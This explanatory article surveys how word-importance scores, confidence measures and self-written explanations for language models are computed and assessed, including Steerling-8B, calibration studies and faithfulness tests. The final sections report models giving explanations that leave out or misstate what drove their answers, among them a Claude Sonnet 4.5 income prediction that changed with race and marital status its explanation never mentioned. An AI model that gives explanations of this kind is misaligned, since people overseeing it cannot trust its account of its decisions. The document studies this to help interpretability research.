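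Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training hides random tokens behind a mask and asks the model to restore them. For a text with masked positions $M$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \ln p(x_i \mid \text{masked text})$$

The training program divides each text into blocks and, for each block, picks the share of tokens to mask uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The model is therefore trained on blocks that range from nearly complete to nearly empty. As in counterfactual training, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the probabilities that the visible words justify, but here the targets are the missing words instead of class labels. Most language models are trained to predict each next word from the complete text before it, so they never see a comparable token that marks a missing word during training.

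For masked words, this training meets the company's condition that a model must have practised on the altered inputs, which it calls validity. Its other condition for a faithful attribution, agreement, has a numerical form. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in a logit and $\hat\Delta$ the change implied by the scores, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance $\xi$.

Even after masked training, a model's word-importance scores can differ from the effect of masking each word. Guide Labs define a word's importance as the fall in the logit when the mask replaces it, which is leave-one-out on the logit. But they compute scores using Integrated Gradients, with the mask's embedding as the starting point. Suppose either "wonderful" or "funny" is enough to raise a logit by 8, and having both raises it no further. If the model treats the two words alike and both move together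 from the mask to their real embeddings, Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 4. Masking only one of them leaves the logit unchanged, so each score overstates the fall by 4. Users can check for these errors by masking words one at a time and comparing the results with the scores.

Training also covers the starting point of Integrated Gradients better than the path it follows. Each token in training is either fully visible or fully masked, so the mixtures of the two embeddings along the path never occur. Guide Labs' description of the path as a series of states the model was trained on is therefore inaccurate. The mask is still a better starting point than a row of zeros, which the model was never trained to treat as a missing word.

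Steerling-8B's attributions to concepts have a firmer mathematical basis than its word scores. Before the last layer, the model splits its internal vector into parts for labelled concepts, parts for unlabelled ones and a remainder. The last layer is linear, so the contributions of these parts add up exactly to the logit:

$$\ell_y = \ell_{\text{labelled}} + \ell_{\text{unlabelled}} + \ell_{\text{remainder}}$$

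Guide Labs ran experiments over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder. These results are about the concepts, so they do not show that the word scores are accurate.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size. Those models used about 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't show how much interpretability lowers performance. Separate comparisons of models with and without the concept layer found that it lowered performance slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with model size. However, they don't isolate the effect of masking, which is what matters for word scores. All of these figures come from the company's tests of its own model.

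## When the classifier is a prompted language model

Many developers now prompt a general language model instead of training a classifier. The prompt contains an instruction, the text to classify and perhaps a few labelled examples, and the developer reads the label from the model's reply. Developers often can't train such a model on texts with gaps, because another company controls its weights. The reply can also be any text, so the developer has to decide what to count as the model's confidence and which parts of the prompt and reply the word scores should cover.

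### Several kinds of confidence

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The closest equivalent of a classifier's confidence is the probability of the label's token. Most of the vocabulary consists of other words, so a developer who wants probabilities that sum to 1 has to divide by the total for the $K$ labels:

$$p_k = \frac{P(t_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(t_j)}$$

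Here $t_k$ is the token for label $k$. Dividing by the total probability of the label tokens can hide the model's doubt. Suppose the text is a scrambled review, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.02 and "negative" 0.005. The other 0.975 goes to words that could begin a sentence such as "This text makes no sense". The formula then returns a confidence of 0.80 in "positive". A prompted model can reject nonsense, which an ordinary softmax classifier can't, but the formula ignores the probability assigned to that rejection.

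A developer can also run the same prompt many times with random sampling and measure the share of runs that give the most common label. If the model writes the label immediately, this share approaches the label's probability. If the model reasons in writing first, the two can differ widely. Suppose seven of ten runs conclude "urgent" and three conclude "routine", and each run gives its label a probability of 0.99 after the reasoning. The share is then only 0.7.

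The simplest option is to ask the model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared this with token probabilities on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. For the token probabilities, they used the probability of each option's letter. They also presented each option as the answer, asked the model whether it was correct, and measured its confidence in three ways. P(True) is the probability of the token "true". The other two are a percentage and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. The table shows the expected calibration error for chat models.

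| Model | Option letter | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

These errors cover all four options, not just the chosen one, so they are not comparable with the errors of about 0.05 for fine-tuned encoders. A model that gave every option 100% would have an error of 0.75, because only one option in four is right. The errors for some of the stated percentages come close to that. Separately stated percentages for the four options need not add up to 100%, and on average their total was far higher.

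Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the opposite, that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The difference may be partly due to asking about wrong options as well as chosen ones.

Much of the error comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. On average it raised accuracy by 3.7 points but increased the calibration error of the letter probabilities by 13 points. The chat format added nearly 3 more points of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and scoring reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average. This explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain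 their stated confidence, since a model could guess and still report 30%.

Stated confidence is also a poor basis for leave-one-out. On the seven-step scale, deleting a word either leaves the confidence unchanged or moves it by about 0.17, so most words in a long text would probably get an importance score of zero.

### The same answer from the model and from a user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then compared models' confidence in identical answers presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence in the model's "own" answers averaged 15.8 points higher with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. The "up to 26%" in the study's abstract is therefore an average for one way of asking, and gaps for individual models ranged from 1.5 to 46 points. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, had gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points respectively.

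Most of the model's "own" answers were not ones it would have chosen, because the researchers put each of the four options in its reply in turn. The percentage question also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared outside multiple choice, with average gaps between 7.5 and 19.6 points on arithmetic problems, questions about common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options.

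The researchers recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is that the answer is right. On MMLU, this lowered the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. But three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so lowering every stated confidence would reduce the error even if the model could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The confidence scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in both versions.

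The experiment means that $f(x)$ can change by many points while the text, label and model stay the same. Anyone who calculates word scores from stated confidence therefore has to keep the wording and position of the answer the same across the altered texts.

### Shortening the question and shortening the examples

Input reduction cut questions to one or two words without changing the answers of recurrent models from 2018. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) reports a related experiment on eight language models, which deleted words by part of speech instead of by importance score. The table shows accuracy for GPT-5.4 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and for GPT-4o on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage.

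| What remains of the text | Limit on the reply (tokens) | GPT-5.4, arithmetic | GPT-4o, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 400 | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| All but articles, prepositions and other function words | 300 | 82.8% | 74.1% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 200 | 41.5% | 35.7% |
| Nouns and numbers | 150 | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| The first 15 nouns and numbers | 20 | 1.1% | 0.0% |

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. Reduced to nouns and numbers, the problem reads roughly "Janet ducks 16 eggs day three breakfast morning muffins friends day four remainder farmers market 2 duck egg dollars day farmers market". A patient reader could still work out that she earns $18. The 15-word version ends at the first "market", so it leaves out the price and can't be solved.

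The yes/no results show that these models did not simply keep guessing. Random guesses would be right about half the time, but GPT-4o was right on only 5.7% of the passages cut to nouns and numbers. The scoring program counted a reply as wrong if it could not find a yes or no in it, which must have happened with most of GPT-4o's replies.

The replies may have been requests for clarification, summaries of the topic or sentences cut off by the length limit, so the falling accuracy has more than one cause. The format of the reply affects accuracy even when the question is intact. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.4% on the full arithmetic problems with this experiment's neutral instruction, but 95.1% when the instruction asked for step-by-step reasoning and a last line beginning "Answer:".

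CAVEWOMAN shows that modern models often fail to give the right answer once the content of a question is removed. It does not show how confident they were, because Adeyemi and colleagues recorded accuracy but not probabilities. A model that still wrote "yes" for a list of nouns could have given that answer a probability of 0.5 or 0.99.

Other parts of a prompt are easier to shorten. Adeyemi and colleagues also tested LLMLingua-2, a program trained to compress prompts. When it removed about half of each arithmetic question, three models scored between 20% and 35%. Its developers report a score of about 79% when it compresses the worked examples before the question.

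Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, looked for the shortest set of examples that preserves a model's output. The task was to translate programming requests into logical expressions. They used delta debugging, a method that programmers developed to find the smallest input that triggers a fault:

1. Split the examples into pieces, starting with two.
2. Try each piece alone. If the output is preserved, keep only that piece and return to step 1.
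3. Otherwise, try leaving out one piece at a time, and keep any deletion that preserves the output.
4. If nothing can go, split the text into smaller pieces. Stop when the pieces can get no smaller.

The output counted as preserved if its logical expressions matched the originals for two test inquiries, on both the first run and a repeat. Across 12 runs, with six models at two sampling temperatures, the method removed an average of 65.3% of the prompt's characters, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%. It could remove the most when the prompt was for one of the largest models. It kept labels such as "P1" and "C1" more often than notes about how one example related to the next.

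All 12 runs started from the same 1,749-character prompt and used the same two inquiries, so the 65.3% figure is weak evidence about prompts in general. The search may also have found text that works only for those inquiries. Four of the six models reproduced the original output in all ten fresh runs at sampling temperature zero. The shortened prompt from one Qwen model produced no usable output on any of the other five models.

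This result shows that the examples were redundant, not that the model was confident on nonsense. The requests themselves stayed whole, so they still contained all the evidence needed for a correct translation. Input reduction, by contrast, removed the evidence for the answer when it cut the question about Astor's money to "did". A comparable test for a prompted classifier would keep the instructions and examples whole, delete words only from the text to be labelled, and record both the label's probability and how often the model declines to choose.

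### Which output, and which inputs

An ordinary classifier has one output to explain. A language model produces a sequence, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The probability of a whole reply is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each calculated from the prompt and the tokens already written. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that word scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until the person computing them has stated five choices. For a model that reads a patient note, writes some reasoning and ends with "urgent", they could be:

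- **The output:** the token "urgent", or the whole reply.
- **The score:** the output's logit, its probability or its log-probability.
- **The eligible inputs:** the words of the note, or also the instructions, the examples and the model's own reasoning.
- **What stays fixed:** for example, the reasoning as the model wrote it.
- **The generation process:** writing from left to right, or filling in masked positions.

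Nguyen's simplest example is a request to translate "The dog is black" into French. If every earlier token can receive a score, the scores for "noir" fall mostly on "Le chien est", which the model has just written and which makes an adjective likely. If only prompt tokens can receive a score, "black" gets the highest. Both heatmaps can be right, but a user who wants to know where "noir" came from needs the prompt-only heatmap.

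Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers that OLMoE, an open-weight model, gave to 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the markers that structure a chat 36%. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. Excluding the generated tokens from the scoring also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

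The choice of score mattered about as much. The correlation between rankings was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and 0.47 for the probability and log-probability. The last figure is surprising because the two gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every token:

$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$$

Both gradients therefore rank the tokens identically at any one point. But Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path, and the factor $p$ gives more weight to the parts of the path where the output is more probable.

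Having the model write the label immediately, as a single token, avoids the problem of generated text, but we still have to decide which words in the prompt should get importance scores. Deleting "positive" from the instruction "Answer positive or negative" could greatly lower the probability of that label, even though the word is not evidence about the review. It usually makes sense to hold the instructions and examples fixed and score only the text being classified.

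If the model reasons first, scoring only the direct effect of the prompt on the label can miss most of the route. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace influence through the intermediate tokens. They set negative scores to zero, scale the scores for each generated token so that they sum to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The total influence, direct and indirect, is

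$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $A^2$ covers routes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ routes through two, and so on. Suppose a note mentions "fever" and "cough", and the model writes "infection" and then "urgent". "Infection" gets 0.8 of its score from "fever" and 0.2 from "cough". "Urgent" gets 0.7 from "infection", 0.1 from "fever" and 0.2 from "cough". Judged by direct effect, "cough" matters more than "fever". Adding the route through "infection" gives "fever" $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66$ and "cough" 0.34, so the order reverses.

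Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% in faithfulness scores. The method still depends on its initial word scores, and multiplying them along a chain does not make unreliable scores reliable. Setting negative scores to zero also hides words that counted against a step in the reasoning.

### Replacing words with a counterfactual editor

Deleting or masking words creates unfamiliar text for a language model too. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, compared two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model. They fine-tuned one to classify film reviews and used the other, which was instruction-tuned, as released. For each version, they measured how improbable 200 intact reviews were under the model and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceeded. They then altered the words that each of three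 attribution methods had marked as important, and counted an altered review as out-of-distribution if its improbability exceeded the threshold.

| Replacement for the marked words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Mask token | 0–0.5% | 93–99% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97–100% |
| Attention mask | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Text from an editor | 0.4–2.0% | 1–11% |

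Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh describe the fine-tuned model as more resilient to damaged text, but their figures are equally consistent with a model that no longer detects the damage, much like the encoders that stayed confident on shuffled sentences. They cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning weakens a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise odd text. A fine-tuned model may therefore treat a review full of mask tokens as no stranger than an intact one without having learned what a missing word means.

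The editor in the last row is another language model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh train it to restore reviews in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are masked, given the correct label. To test an attribution method, they mask the 10% of tokens it ranks highest and give the editor the label that the classifier ranked second. The editor then fills the gaps with text that suits that label. If the classifier's prediction does not change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. A method does well if the prediction changes after only a few tokens are replaced.

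On film reviews, with the fine-tuned model and one of the three editors, gradient length needed an average of 33.5% of the tokens, compared with 35.5% for leave-one-out and 44.6% for a random order. Integrated Gradients needed 45.7%, no better than random, but it used only five steps, far fewer than usual. The differences were smaller with the instruction-tuned model. Leave-one-out needed 40.8% and a random order 44.8%, and on news articles no method consistently beat random.

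The editor keeps the text fluent but deliberately adds evidence for the other label, so the prediction may change regardless of what the replaced words contributed. A method that marked every adjective without using the classifier might do well, since adjectives are convenient places to insert an opinion. The test therefore measures how easily someone could reverse the decision by rewriting the marked words, which is useful to know but differs from the effect of removing them.

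### Explanations that the model writes itself

A language model can also explain its label in sentences. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its first answer. For six of the seven datasets, the similar case was a real record that differed from the first in at most two features.

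Mayne and colleagues report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. The benefit varied by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43% on diabetes.

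This test avoids the main weakness of deletion tests because the new cases are complete and realistic descriptions. It does not show that the explanations are more useful than a heatmap, since the predictors were never given one.

Part of the benefit could come from any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points, so roughly 90% of the benefit came from reasoning that another model could supply. The remaining difference is statistically significant, which suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about its own decision that other models lack.

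The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The table pools the results for all 18.

| Stated confidence | Model's answer correct | Predictors right without explanation | Predictors right with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 67.4% | 79.4% |
| Medium | 58.1% | 68.6% | 78.8% |
| Low | 67.8% | 59.4% | 63.9% |

Stated confidence was useless here for judging whether a prediction was correct, but it did indicate how much the explanation would help. In all the proprietary frontier models, explanations helped more at high confidence than at medium. The gains were 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium for Claude Opus 4.5, and 11.5 and 9.1 for GPT-5.2. Smaller open-weight models showed no consistent pattern. The models chose "low" for only about 2% of predictions, so that row is less certain. Perhaps models state high confidence when one or two clear criteria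 decide the case, and such criteria are easy to put into words.

For the ten models with published figures, Mayne and colleagues call between 6% and 15% of the explanations highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. This count may include cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation. But some explanations clearly failed. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

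A model's written reasons can also leave out what drove its answer. In one income prediction, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation did not mention race or marital status, yet its answer changed when those details changed. This does not appear to be a general pattern of hiding sensitive traits. Across the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when the two cases being compared differed in race, sex or age, but were more likely to mislead when they differed in education.

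Earlier studies looked for omissions in a model's explanations by planting a cue in the prompt, such as a hint at the wrong answer, and checking whether the explanation mentioned it. Mayne and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly resist such hints, so these tests can detect fewer omissions. A user who suspects that a real feature, such as marital status, influenced a prediction can still test this by changing the feature in the description and running the model several times on each version, since a single changed answer could be due to random sampling.
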